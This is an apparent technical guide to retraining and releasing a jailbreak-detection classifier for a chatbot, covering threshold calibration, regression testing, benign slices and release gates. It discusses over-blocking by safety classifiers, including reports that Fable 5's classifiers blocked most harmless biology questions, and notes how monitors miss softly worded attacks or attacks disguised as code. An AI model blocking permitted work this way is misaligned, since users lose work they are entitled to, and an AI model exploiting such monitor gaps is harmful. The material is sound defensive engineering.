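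A fixed scale can also hide a bad update. If a retrained classifier had lost most of its ability to detect attacks, its conversion table would still map a score of 0.5 to a 0.1% false-positive rate. Berlin therefore evaluates candidate versions separately, by comparing their detection rates at the same false-positive rate.

### Limiting the chance of overshooting the target

A threshold chosen from a sample will be at least slightly off, because the sample never matches the traffic exactly. The error can be large when the sample is small. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) set thresholds for detecting a watermark with a target false-positive rate of 5%. Over 20 random splits of the data, the actual rates ranged from about 2.4% to 8.6%.

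The usual method is to choose the lowest threshold that flags no more than a target share of the benign examples in a sample. If the target is a limit that the operator has promised to respect, this method is unsuitable, because the true false-positive rate exceeds the target about half the time. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) demonstrated this with 1,000 simulated data sets and a target of 5%. Only about half of the thresholds chosen this way had a true false-positive rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several parts of the sample, did no better.

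Neyman-Pearson classification, named after two statisticians who worked on hypothesis testing, means detecting as much as possible while keeping the false-positive rate under a chosen limit α. Tong and colleagues add a second number, δ, which is the risk of exceeding the limit that the operator will accept. They sort n benign scores that played no part in training from lowest to highest and put the threshold at the k-th score. The classifier flags anything above it. The probability that the true false-positive rate exceeds α is then at most

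v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j), summed from j = k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. This is the probability that at least k of the n benign scores fall below the threshold that would give a rate of exactly α. The operator picks the smallest k for which v(k) is no more than δ. The rule works with any classifier that produces a score, and the scores don't have to follow a bell curve.

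For the invented service, with 100,000 benign requests, a false-positive limit of 0.10% and a 5% risk of exceeding it, the rule leaves 83 benign scores above the threshold instead of 100. This raises the threshold from 3.37 to about 3.43 and lowers detection by roughly one percentage point. That loss seems acceptable because the change cuts the chance of exceeding the limit from 50% to 5%.

A small sample lowers detection much more. The rule requires at least log δ / log(1 − α) benign examples, which is 59 when α and δ are both 5%, and 2,995 when the false-positive limit α is 0.10% and δ is still 5%. With only that minimum, the threshold has to be the highest benign score in the sample. In the invented service, detection would then typically be about 83%, so the operator would lose most of the gain from retraining because it had collected too few benign requests.

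The guarantee assumes that the benign examples are independent and come from the same source as future traffic, and neither assumption is quite true of a chatbot. A single user's script can send thousands of nearly identical requests, and if one scores above the threshold, the rest probably do too. Sampling a few requests from each of many users reduces this problem. The formula does not protect against a change in what users ask after the operator sets the threshold.

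### Uneven effects and later drift

Resetting the threshold restores the overall false-positive rate, but some users may still get more false flags than before retraining. If all the invented service's extra false flags fall on the quarter of benign requests that are about code, the false-positive rate for those requests is 0.70% at the old threshold. Raising the threshold to about 3.39 returns the overall rate to its original 0.10%. The rate for code requests is then about 0.29%, nearly three times what it was before retraining, while the rate for all other requests falls to about 0.035%.

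The overall false-positive rate can change little while the rate for one kind of request rises a lot. When Shire and Kim replaced Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini, the overall rate went up by only about 17%, but the probe flagged more than twice as many of the safe prompts in XSTest.

The operator could set a higher threshold for requests about code, but attackers would then benefit from disguising their requests as programming. The attack that prompted the retraining may already do this. Retraining with more hard negatives about code is slower but deals with the cause.

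A threshold can also go out of date when the classifier hasn't changed. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) describes a system that identifies ships by their radio signals. A threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate produced 20.9% when the researchers used it unchanged at least ten days later, although the system still ranked signals about as well as before. Resetting the threshold on recent signals lowered the rate to 5.3%. Chatbot traffic may drift faster or slower than radio signals, but an operator can check by periodically scoring fresh benign traffic.

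An operator can automate the reset by adjusting the threshold so that the classifier always flags the same share of live traffic, but this is safe only while attacks stay equally common. Before retraining, the invented service flags about 1,160 requests a day. If attacks rose from 200 a day to 2,000 and the operator held the number of flags at 1,160, the classifier could catch at most 58% of them, even if every flag were correct. Shire and Kim tested a similar method on traffic in which the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%. The threshold rose so far that detection fell to between 20% and 32%, depending on the cell. A reset based on known benign requests avoids this problem because an increase in attacks doesn't change the scores of those requests.

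## Testing the retrained classifier against the old one

After setting the new threshold, the operator runs the old and retrained versions on the same inputs and compares their decisions. The inputs come from a regression suite, a set of labelled attacks and benign requests that the operator runs on every candidate version. A regression is an input that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong, either an attack it now misses or a benign request it now flags.

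### The parts of the suite

A suite for an attack classifier needs six parts, and the operator has to keep all of them out of the training data.

| Part | What it measures | Keeping it out of training | Refreshing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack that prompted the update | Whether the fix works | Set aside some of the original reports before generating training examples | Move it to the archive of earlier attacks after release |
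| Unseen variants of that attack | Whether the fix covers other wordings | Get them from people or tools that had no part in making the training data | Write new ones for each update |
| Earlier attacks | Whether the classifier has forgotten any | Split each technique's examples once, when the technique first appears | Add each new technique |
| Ordinary benign traffic | The false-positive rate that users will experience | Use different users and later dates than the training data | Draw a new sample every month or so |
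| Hard negatives | False positives on requests that resemble attacks | Use a different source from the training examples | Add complaints about the last release |
| Benign slices | False positives by topic, language and user group | As for ordinary traffic | Add slices as new uses appear |

An operator can easily inflate the measured detection rate by splitting the data after generating variants. Suppose it has 30 reports of a new attack, generates 2,000 variants from them, and sets aside a random tenth of the variants for testing. Nearly every test example will closely resemble examples in the training data, so the detection rate will look excellent even if the classifier has learned little beyond those 30 wordings. Holding back five or ten of the original reports before generating any variants avoids this.

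Another weakness of stored attacks is that attackers wrote them to get past an older version. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, measured how much this matters for image classifiers. They generated fresh attacks against each of seven models designed to resist adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that cause a classifier to make mistakes. When they replaced a model with one that was more robust on average, the fresh attacks succeeded on roughly 2% to 6% of images where attacks on the old model had failed. Replaying the old attacks could have missed these. The suite should therefore include an automated attacker that generates new attacks against each version, as well as saved prompts.

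The operator also needs a separate result for each earlier technique, to catch any forgetting.

The sample of ordinary traffic will contain some attacks unless someone removes them. In the invented service, 100,000 requests include about 20. If the operator treats every request as benign, each attack that only the retrained version catches will look like a new false positive. These attacks do more harm if the operator also uses the sample to set the threshold. Shire and Kim deliberately contaminated a set of 1,000 benign prompts with the harmful prompts that their probe scored highest. When these made up 1% of the set, the new threshold was so high that the probe flagged fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

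Traffic can also leak into training unintentionally. Uber runs the guardrail for its customer-facing AI agents in shadow mode on live traffic. Uber then adds legitimate requests that are missing from the guardrail's list of allowed uses to that list, according to *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026). This is a sensible way to reduce false positives, but requests used to shape the guardrail are no longer a fair test of it.

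A new sample each month makes results from different months hard to compare, since a rise in false positives could come from the classifier or from the sample. The operator can tell which by keeping the old version and running it on the new sample too. This method helps operators that delete traffic after a fixed period and so can't keep one sample for years.

New subjects are harder to plan for. Ming and colleagues describe how Sangfor finds unfamiliar traffic. The system turns each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures its average distance from the ten nearest training examples. It keeps the conversations whose distance is greater than that of 99% of the training examples from their own neighbours, and groups similar ones. When a group reaches 30 conversations, staff decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask about,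 or noise. Sangfor uses this to look for threats, but the harmless groups would make good new slices for the benign tests.

### Public over-refusal benchmarks

XSTest is probably the best-known public prompt set for measuring over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Some of its safe prompts use words like "kill" in a harmless sense, such as killing a computer process. An operator can use public sets to compare its classifier with other companies' classifiers on prompts that its own staff didn't choose. These sets may also cover kinds of request that the staff overlooked.

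The sets are small, however. XSTest has 450 prompts, but *Safety for Whom?* (2026) notes that only 250 are safe. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.8% on XSTest for its own guardrail, which is 12 prompts out of 250. The true rate on such prompts could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. Even a perfect score would only show that the rate is below about 1.2%, which is still well above the old classifier's rate of 0.10% on ordinary traffic in the invented service.

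Benchmark scores can also exaggerate the differences between classifiers. *PGuard* (2026) tested several variants of one guardrail on XSTest and a similar set called OR-Bench. Their average false-positive rates on user prompts ranged from about 6% to 15% on these benchmarks, but only from 3.7% to 5.1% on benign text from real use. An operator that chose a variant by its benchmark score might therefore see a much smaller drop in false positives than it expected.

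Many published scores measure how often a chatbot refuses, as judged by another model, rather than how often a classifier flags prompts. *Safety for Whom?* counts any judge output that lacks the expected wording as a non-refusal, so a formatting problem could make a model look less cautious than it is. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) combines refusals of safe prompts and answers to unsafe ones into a single XSTest error rate. A model that refuses 10% of safe prompts and answers no unsafe ones therefore scores the same as one that refuses no safe prompts and answers 12.5% of unsafe ones. An operator should run the prompts through its own classifier and count only the flags on safe ones.

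### Why totals mislead

Suppose the operator of the invented service runs both versions of the classifier on 100,000 benign requests at the same threshold. The old version flags 100 and the new one flags 250.

| | New version flags | New version passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Old version passes | 170 | 99,730 | 99,900 |
| Total | 250 | 99,750 | 100,000 |

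The new version blocks 150 more requests than the old one. That is the net result of blocking 170 requests that used to go through and no longer flagging 20 others. The two groups of requests probably come from different people, so a programmer whose daily script has stopped working gains nothing when a biologist's question gets through.

The gap between the net change and the number of regressions can be much larger. If the operator resets the threshold so that the new version also flags 100 requests, the totals will be identical, but the old version might have flagged only 50 of the same requests. The other 50 would be regressions, and the false-positive rate would not show them.

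In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two copies of the same image-classification network, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one with the other would therefore introduce new mistakes on about 5% of images without changing the accuracy. Yan and colleagues call these new mistakes negative flips, and much of the later research uses the term.

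McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, can show whether the change in the false-positive rate is larger than chance would explain. It ignores the requests that both versions treat alike. If the two versions had the same false-positive rate, a request on which they disagree would be equally likely to fall in either group, so about 95 of the 190 disagreements should be new flags. The actual number is 170. Writing b for the requests that only the new version flags and c for those that only the old one flags, the test statistic is

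(b − c)² / (b + c) = (170 − 20)² / 190 ≈ 118

If both versions had the same false positive rate, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so a value of 118 practically rules out chance. Treating the results as two separate samples would give only about 64, because that method doesn't account for both versions classifying the same requests. Based on the same counts, the estimated true rise is between about 123 and 177 false positives per 100,000 benign requests, or roughly 1,200 to 1,800 a day in the invented service.

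If there are only a few disagreements, the operator should use the exact version of the test, which calculates how likely repeated coin tosses are to produce a split at least that uneven. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends a one-sided exact test to check whether a changed language model has become less accurate, and reports that the test can detect a fall of 0.3%. An attack classifier needs a more sensitive comparison, because the rise in the invented service is only 0.15 percentage points.

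The pairing also reduces the labelling work. Staff only have to read the 200 or so requests on which the versions disagree, instead of all 100,000, to remove any that are really attacks.

With enough data, even a rise too small to matter to users will produce a high statistic. The statistic can also be low when there are regressions. For example, it is zero if the retrained classifier adds 50 flags and removes 50 others. The operator should report the number of regressions next to the test result and read a sample of them. Near-identical requests from one customer's script shouldn't count as independent evidence, just as they shouldn't when setting the threshold.

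Some classifiers are language models whose answers vary from run to run, so the old and new versions can disagree for reasons unrelated to retraining. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) applies a method from clinical psychology to the same problem in language model tests. It runs each item several times, divides the change in the score by its standard error, and treats the change as real only if the result exceeds 1.96. A check that needs less compute is to run the old version twice. If 15 requests go from passed to flagged between the two runs, perhaps 15 of the 170 regressions are noise.

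### How large each part should be

A test with no false positives only puts an upper limit on the false positive rate. If a classifier flags none of 3,000 benign requests, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%, because a classifier with that rate would have a 5% chance of flagging none. In general, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of requests. Flagging none of 3,000 requests would rule out the retrained classifier's 0.25% rate, but it wouldn't distinguish a rate of 0.08% from one of 0.01%.

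Comparing two versions takes more data. On 3,000 requests, the old version in the invented service would flag about 3 and the new one about 7 or 8. If these counts came from separate samples, the difference could easily be due to chance. If both versions ran on the same requests and disagreed as often as the table shows, about 7,000 requests would give the operator roughly an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Smaller changes need much larger samples. If the rate rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, with 30 new flags and 10 removed ones per 100,000 requests, the operator would need about 80,000 requests for the same chance.

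Attacks are much scarcer than benign requests, but testing on them takes fewer examples because the operator is checking a detection rate near 95% rather than a false positive rate near 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that the classifier detects more than 95% of attacks using a particular technique, the operator needs 59 varied examples with no misses. If the operator has only 20 and the classifier catches them all, the true detection rate could still be as low as 86%. At 59 examples per technique, an archive of 20 techniques needs about 1,200 attacks, which is manageable if the operator saves examples as they arrive.

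### Benign slices

A slice is a subset of the test data whose examples share something, such as a subject, a language or a type of user. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give an example of why slices are necessary. A doctor uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy whether patients will have to return to hospital, and she learns from experience to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions about elderly patients, even though the system's average accuracy has improved.

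A random sample of traffic usually contains too few requests from a small slice, such as pharmacology, to show whether the false positive rate for that slice has changed. If 1% of benign requests are about pharmacology, a sample of 100,000 benign requests will contain about 1,000 of them, and a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.10% will flag about one. If the rate for pharmacology triples, it will flag about three, a difference that could easily be chance. The operator should collect extra requests for each slice it cares about, perhaps 10,000 per slice, and then weight each slice by its real share of traffic when calculating the overall rate.

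Testing more slices also produces more false alarms. If the operator tests 40 slices and flags any difference that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, it should expect about two false alarms even if nothing has changed. Retesting the flagged slices on a fresh sample will usually show whether the difference is real.

An overall score can hide a classifier's large effect on one slice of the tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from deeplearning.ai, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 with its launch classifiers twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%.

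The most detailed published breakdown is an unsigned report, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. In June 2026, its author gave Fable 5 the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice exam questions. Opus 4.8, used as a control, answered all of the same questions.

| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
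| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| Total | 43 of 120 |

The headline rate of 36% mostly reflects the choice of subjects. The classifiers blocked 43 of the 60 questions in biology, virology, chemistry and medicine, including one on why tall giraffes might survive better after a change in their environment. They blocked none of the other 60. Testing only the first four subjects would have given a rate of 72%, and adding more mathematics questions could have lowered it to almost any level. The separate rates are much more useful because they show that the problem was severe in the life sciences and chemistry.

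Some of the report's conclusions are too strong for a sample of 15 questions per subject. The report stresses that high-school biology had a higher block rate than virology, but if the true rates were equal, a gap this large would still occur about one time in ten. All 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics passed, but this shows only that the block rate in those subjects was probably below 6%, and a rate close to 6% would still be terrible for ordinary traffic. The questions were also the first 15 in each subject, not a random sample.

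The exam probe found no blocks in computer security, but Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Both could be right, because exam questions about security concepts are very different from tasks that involve attacking software. A cybersecurity slice therefore needs separate groups for explaining, defending and attacking.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the report. Its author, whose identity is unclear, warns that the rates describe one configuration at one time, since Anthropic can change the classifiers without changing the model. The author also received error messages from Anthropic's Claude Code tool, whereas deeplearning.ai reports that the tool automatically sent flagged prompts to Opus 4.8, so the author may have used different settings. The author calls the blocks a "mis-fire", but many of them may have been part of Anthropic's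 deliberate safety margin.

Still, a small fixed set like this can detect large changes. If someone ran the same 15 biology questions after the August update and six or more got through, the probability of such a one-sided change by chance would be about 3% or less under the exact version of McNemar's test. Showing that the false-positive rate had become acceptable would take many more questions.

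### How often updates cause regressions

Ordinary training doesn't specifically discourage regressions, because it penalises a mistake equally whether or not the old version made it. Bansal and colleagues measured how well updates avoided regressions with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct decisions that the new version also gets right. They trained simple classifiers on 200 examples, then trained new ones on 5,000. For one model that predicted deaths in hospital, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the compatibility score was only 0.40. This is an extreme case, since few operators would deploy a classifier trained on 200 examples.

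Regressions also matter because users adapt to a system's mistakes. In an experiment with an imaginary assembly line, Bansal and colleagues paid people to decide whether to accept an AI's advice or work out the answer themselves at a cost. Halfway through, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the new version made mistakes where the old one had been reliable, people did worse than they would have with no update. Users of an attack classifier can't overrule it, but developers learn which requests get through and design their products accordingly.

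The closest evidence for security classifiers comes from malware detection. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) repeatedly updated detectors on apps from successive three-month periods. When they used one common update method on a set of 75,000 apps, an average of 3.4% of malware samples went from detected to missed after an update, and 0.49% of benign apps went from passed to flagged. The second rate is almost three times the 0.17% rate of benign regressions for the attack classifier in the invented service.

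### Reducing regressions

The simplest idea is to give more weight in training to examples that the old version got right. Yan and colleagues found that this helped very little on one set of images and made matters worse on another. They had more success with focal distillation, which adds a penalty for moving away from the old version's scores. For a classifier with a single score s, the penalty on each example is

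[α + β · 1(old version correct)] · ½(s_new − s_old)²

where 1(old version correct) is 1 if the old version classified the example correctly and 0 if it didn't. The α part holds the new version close to the old one everywhere, while the β part applies only where the old version was right. In Yan and colleagues' main test, focal distillation cut new mistakes from 6.44% of images to 2.35%, and the overall error rate hardly changed.

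An operator retraining against a new attack should be careful with α. The old version gave that attack a low score, and the α part of the penalty pulls the new version's score back down towards it. Ghiani and colleagues' results fit this, since increasing α reduced regressions but also lowered F1.

Their results also show that the method can reduce detection. On the set of 75,000 apps, the penalty cut malware regressions from 3.4% to 1.2%, and detection fell by less than one percentage point. On a larger set, regressions fell from 2.9% to 1.75%, but detection dropped from 85% to 81%. That is a poor trade for most operators, because the classifier becomes more consistent but misses more malware overall.

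Training on all the old and new data together worked better. On the larger set, it cut malware regressions to 0.5% and raised detection to 92%. Ghiani and colleagues treat this as an ideal that is impractical for antivirus companies, whose data can run to billions of examples. Attack classifiers often have far less training data. Sangfor already retrains on all the data it has kept, and an operator of that size should probably do the same before trying a special penalty.

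Focal distillation can also weaken a classifier against adaptive attacks. When Angioni and colleagues applied it to their robust image models, it reduced ordinary regressions, but the error rate under attack rose by an average of 15 percentage points. Their own method also applies the penalty to attacks generated during training. It kept the error rate under attack about the same and reduced regressions under attack by only 0.18 points on average. They tested only classifiers of small everyday images, so the numbers may not carry over to jailbreaks. Even so, an operator using such a penalty should run new attacks against the retrained classifier before releasing it.

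Other methods change what the operator deploys. Yan and colleagues found that averaging several networks reduced new mistakes to 1.7%, but the combined model was about 16 times as large. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes research on keeping the old model running and choosing between its answer and the new model's for each input.

The two obvious ways to combine the old and new versions of an attack classifier both have problems. If the system blocks a request only when both versions flag it, false positives in the sample fall to 80 and none of the 170 regressions remain, but the attack that prompted the update gets through again because the old version never caught it. If the system blocks a request when either version flags it, it still catches every attack the old version caught, but false positives rise to 270.

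A selective rule could avoid this by using the old version only where the new one is likely to have regressed. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates to open language models and tested whether such cases could be predicted from the new model's confidence or from several measures of how far its output had moved from the old model's. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while the measures of change helped more often on harder mathematics and code. No measure was best for every update. Sheng and Lu also built a working demonstration that sends risky inputs back to the old model, but they did not test attack classifiers. An operator would have to find out which measure works on its own traffic and pay to run both versions.

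## Setting the release gate and rolling the update out

Most retrainings improve some test results and worsen others, so the operator needs a rule for deciding whether to release. A release gate is a set of written conditions that a new version must meet before it replaces the old one. The operator should write these conditions before seeing the results, because a team that has just spent a week getting the classifier to catch an embarrassing attack will find it easy to accept a few more false positives.

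The conditions have to cover both missed attacks and false positives, since a classifier that flagged everything would pass any gate that set only a minimum detection rate. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic similarly advises testing whole models by measuring both how often they comply with harmful requests and how often they reject harmless ones.

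### Conditions for release

The table applies one possible gate to the retrained classifier in the invented service. The reset column shows the worst case, in which all 7 attacks missed because of the higher threshold use the new technique. Both columns are calculated on the assumption that all the extra false flags fall on requests about code.

| Condition | Limit | Retrained, old threshold | Retrained, threshold reset |
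|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of unseen variants of the new attack | At least 90% | Nearly 100% | About 77% |
| Detection of earlier attacks | At most 2 points below the old version | No loss | No loss |
| False-positive rate on all benign traffic | At most 0.12% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| False-positive rate on any benign slice | At most 0.20% | 0.70% for code | About 0.29% for code |

The new version fails at both thresholds, and no threshold in between would pass. To catch 27 of the 30 new attacks in the worst case, the operator would have to accept an overall false-positive rate of about 0.17%. The best response is probably to retrain again with more harmless code requests that resemble the attack. If the attack is too dangerous for the operator to wait, they can release this version as an emergency exception.

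The detection minimum should count attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) rewrote each of 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt forms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, every monitor it tested was between 1.1 and 6.4 times as likely to catch a request that the main model refused as one that it answered. The main model answered 344 of the requests only when they were softly worded, and the monitors missed between 153 and 321 of these.

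Suppose the main model in the invented service would refuse 150 of the 200 daily attacks without a classifier. A classifier that caught those 150 and 33 of the other 50 would detect 91.5% of all attacks but stop only 66% of those that could do damage. Newly reported jailbreaks are a fair test because they have already got past the main model. The archive of earlier attacks is more likely to give a misleading detection rate, because newer models may refuse many of them anyway. The operator should run the archive through the current model and report detection separately for the attacks it still answers.

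For earlier attacks, many teams would naturally release a new version if it isn't significantly worse than the old one. But a small test can hardly ever show a significant loss, so this rule favours operators with few test attacks. Medical researchers avoid the problem with non-inferiority tests, which check that a new drug is not worse than the existing one by more than a stated margin. The operator chooses a margin m and releases the classifier only if it is confident that

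D_new − D_old > −m

Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points and the operator tests both versions on 1,000 earlier attacks. The new version misses 20 that the old one caught and catches 15 that the old one missed, a net loss of half a point. With 95% confidence, the true loss is no more than about 1.5 points, so the new version passes. If the operator had only 200 attacks, and the new version missed 4 that the old one caught and caught 3 that it missed, the measured loss would be the same. But the true loss could be as large as 2.7 points, so the new version would fail until the operator had tested more attacks.

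The margin should reflect how much harm the extra misses could do. In the invented service, a 2-point margin on the 170 daily attacks that use older techniques allows three or four more misses a day. That may be tolerable for attacks that extract rude jokes, but not for attacks that extract working exploits.

The operator also needs enough data to check the false-positive limits. If the classifier flags 100 of 100,000 fresh benign requests, the true rate could be as high as about 0.118%, just within the limit of 0.12%. Slices are harder to check because they contain fewer examples. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, found no false positives in three of its six categories of harm, but it had only 115 to 118 harmless English examples in each category, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 3.2%. To support a limit of 0.20%, an operator needs about 1,500 examples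 from a slice, even if the classifier flags none of them, and should record any smaller slice as untested rather than passed.

When a slice fails, the operator should read the flagged examples before deciding what to fix. The service in *SITO* wrongly flagged 4.3% of original Ukrainian text and 1.3% of English, although the margins of error overlapped. All the Ukrainian false positives were texts that differed only slightly from harmful ones. Ukrainian translations of the English examples had a false positive rate of 0.8%, so the near-harmful wording probably caused the problem more than the language did.

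### The price of the last catches

Returning to the old threshold would catch the last 7 attacks a day but add roughly 200 benign flags for each one. The average across all 30 extra attacks is only 50 because the reset threshold catches the other 23 without adding any benign flags.

The table extends the calculation to other thresholds, using the same bell curves as before.

| False-positive rate | Attacks caught per day | Benign requests flagged per day | Extra benign flags per extra attack |
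|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015% | 160 | about 150 | – |
| 0.10% | 183 | about 1,000 | about 40 |
| 0.25% | 190 | about 2,500 | about 200 |
| 0.50% | 194 | about 5,000 | about 600 |
| 1% | 197 | about 10,000 | about 1,800 |

Lowering the threshold raises the number of benign requests flagged for each additional attack caught, because attacks are scarcer and benign requests more common at lower scores. This number also rises within each step, from about 110 at a rate of 0.10% to nearly 400 at 0.25%. An operator that will accept no more than 100 should therefore stop just below 0.10%.

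To choose a maximum price, the operator has to compare the harm from an attack with the cost of a false flag. Write H for the harm that a successful attack does, s for the chance that an attack the classifier misses will succeed despite the other defences, C for the cost of one false flag, and k for the number of extra false flags per extra catch. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if

s × H > k × C

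Suppose the service uses fallback, and each user loses about a minute to a slightly worse answer. Users then lose a little over three hours to 200 false flags. If the service refuses instead, and each user spends 20 minutes finding another way to do the work, they lose about 67 hours. If only one missed attack in ten would succeed, the time lost per successful attack prevented is ten times higher, or about 33 hours with fallback and 670 with refusal.

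Preventing a break-in at a hospital is well worth 33 hours of minor inconvenience, but 670 hours is too much just to stop someone getting a phishing email that another chatbot would write. Many real decisions fall between these extremes, partly because nobody can estimate H very well. But the calculation shows why an operator can use a lower threshold with fallback than with refusal.

The operator's estimate of false flags per extra attack caught is also less precise than its estimate of the average across all attacks caught. If it tested 200 attacks and the lower threshold caught 7 more, the true number could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 because of chance alone. Lowering the threshold would then add between roughly 100 and 500 false flags for each extra attack caught. An operator close to its limit should test more attacks that score near the threshold before it decides.

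### From single requests to whole sessions

A rate that looks tiny per request can affect a large share of sessions. A coding agent may make a hundred requests to finish one job, and the classifier checks each of them. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n checks would be

1 − (1 − F)^n

If each session has 100 checks, a false-positive rate of 0.10% causes at least one false flag in about 9.5% of sessions, and a rate of 0.25% does so in about 22%. A user who runs one such session a day for 20 working days has about an 86% chance of at least one false flag at the lower rate and a 99% chance at the higher one.

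Keeping the share of affected sessions below 1% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. At that rate, the retrained classifier in the invented service would catch about 154 attacks a day, fewer than the old version caught. Services with long agent sessions may therefore have to make each flag less disruptive, for example by retrying one step with another model instead of stopping the whole job.

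In practice, flags cluster, partly because a session often repeats the same text in every request. Suppose the invented service's 1,000,000 daily requests come in 10,000 sessions of 100 requests, with 1,000 false flags among them. If the flags were independent, they would affect about 950 sessions. If each affected session had ten, they would affect only 100. Clustering means fewer people see a false flag, but those who do may find the service unusable.

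The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* relays a possible example. Mike Famulare, who studies disease modelling at the Gates Foundation, reported that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of practically every session he started in Claude Code, even when he typed only "hello!". This is one user's report, and the cause is unclear. The headline is also misleading, because Anthropic's figure of under 5% covers all fallbacks, not just greetings. But if the report is accurate, we can learn almost nothing about this user's experience from an average over sessions.

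An operator can avoid assuming independence by taking a sample of benign sessions, recording the highest score in each, and setting the threshold so that only the chosen share of sessions ever reaches it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tested several monitors that check an exchange repeatedly while keeping false alarms to a set level. In one test, Llama Guard scored conversations between red-teamers and a chatbot after every turn. All the monitors stayed within the false-alarm limit, but they varied widely in how well they detected harm. They did much better when the underlying classifier's developers had trained it to judge unfinished text.

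In addition to the per-request limit, the gate should limit the share of benign sessions that the classifier interrupts. It should also limit how many users get many false flags, such as no more than 1 in 10,000 with five or more in a week. This per-user limit would catch a problem like the one Famulare described, which would not show up in the averages.

### Emergency exceptions

A severe attack can justify releasing a version that fails the false-positive conditions. The gate's rules should specify one person who can approve such an exception, and a deputy for when that person is away. Whoever approves it should record which condition they waived, why, and the date the exception ends.

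The expiry date keeps a temporary exception from becoming permanent through neglect. Once the operator has blocked the attack, it is no longer under pressure to act, and the extra false positives affect scattered users who may not know that the classifier has changed. In the invented service, running the retrained classifier at the old threshold for 14 days would catch about 100 more attacks than the reset threshold but wrongly flag about 21,000 more requests. After the 14 days, the system should return to the reset threshold unless the named person renews the exception in writing.

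The exception for emergency releases should not waive the minimum detection rate on the new attack. A version that doesn't stop the attack doesn't justify an emergency release, and it may still block more harmless requests.

Anthropic's release of Fable 5's cyber classifier in June looked much like an exception of this kind, but without a public expiry date. Anthropic said it would keep refining the classifier to reduce false positives but did not say by when. Fable 5.1 eased the cyber safeguards two months later, but in July users had no way of knowing how long the extra blocks would last.

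### The gates at Sangfor and Anthropic

Sangfor has published its numerical rule for releasing an update. In Ming and colleagues' account, a new version can go live if it has an F1 score of at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If its score on the new threat is below 90, the system generates new training data and starts again. In all other cases, the system puts the version through an extra stage of reinforcement learning and tests it again. Staff take over a threat that the system repeatedly fails to handle.

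Two of the six updates that Ming and colleagues describe failed the rule at first. The version trained on classical Chinese scored 92.7, and the one trained on role-play scored 93.5. After the extra stage, they scored 96.7 and 98.4 and went live.

The rule sets no separate limit on false positives. The role-play test set has 1,260 harmful examples and 643 benign ones. A version that caught every harmful example could wrongly flag 132 of the benign ones, or about 20%, and still score 95. For dangerous safety advice, such a version could wrongly flag 13 of 56 benign examples, or 23%. The role-play version that Sangfor released flagged only 1.7%, but the rule would have allowed a much higher rate.

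The extra stage may also push a classifier towards more false positives, because it penalises missed attacks more heavily than wrongful flags. The low false-positive rate on role-play suggests it did little harm there. Sangfor also has a release review that might catch a version that flags too much, but Ming and colleagues do not describe its criteria.

Another weakness is that the rule compares each version only with the one before. A score could fall from 97 to 77 over four updates without ever losing more than 5 points at once. No score fell that far, but the score on classical Chinese slipped in three updates in a row, from 96.7 to 95.2, before recovering in the fifth round. An operator can prevent a slow decline by also comparing each version with the best earlier score on each threat.

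Anthropic has not stated comparable limits for the Fable 5 retraining. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards, which is good practice because testing only the new version can't show what changed. Anthropic's summary describes both as extraordinarily strong but gives no scores, so readers can't tell from it whether the new version was better. The summary also doesn't mention false positives.

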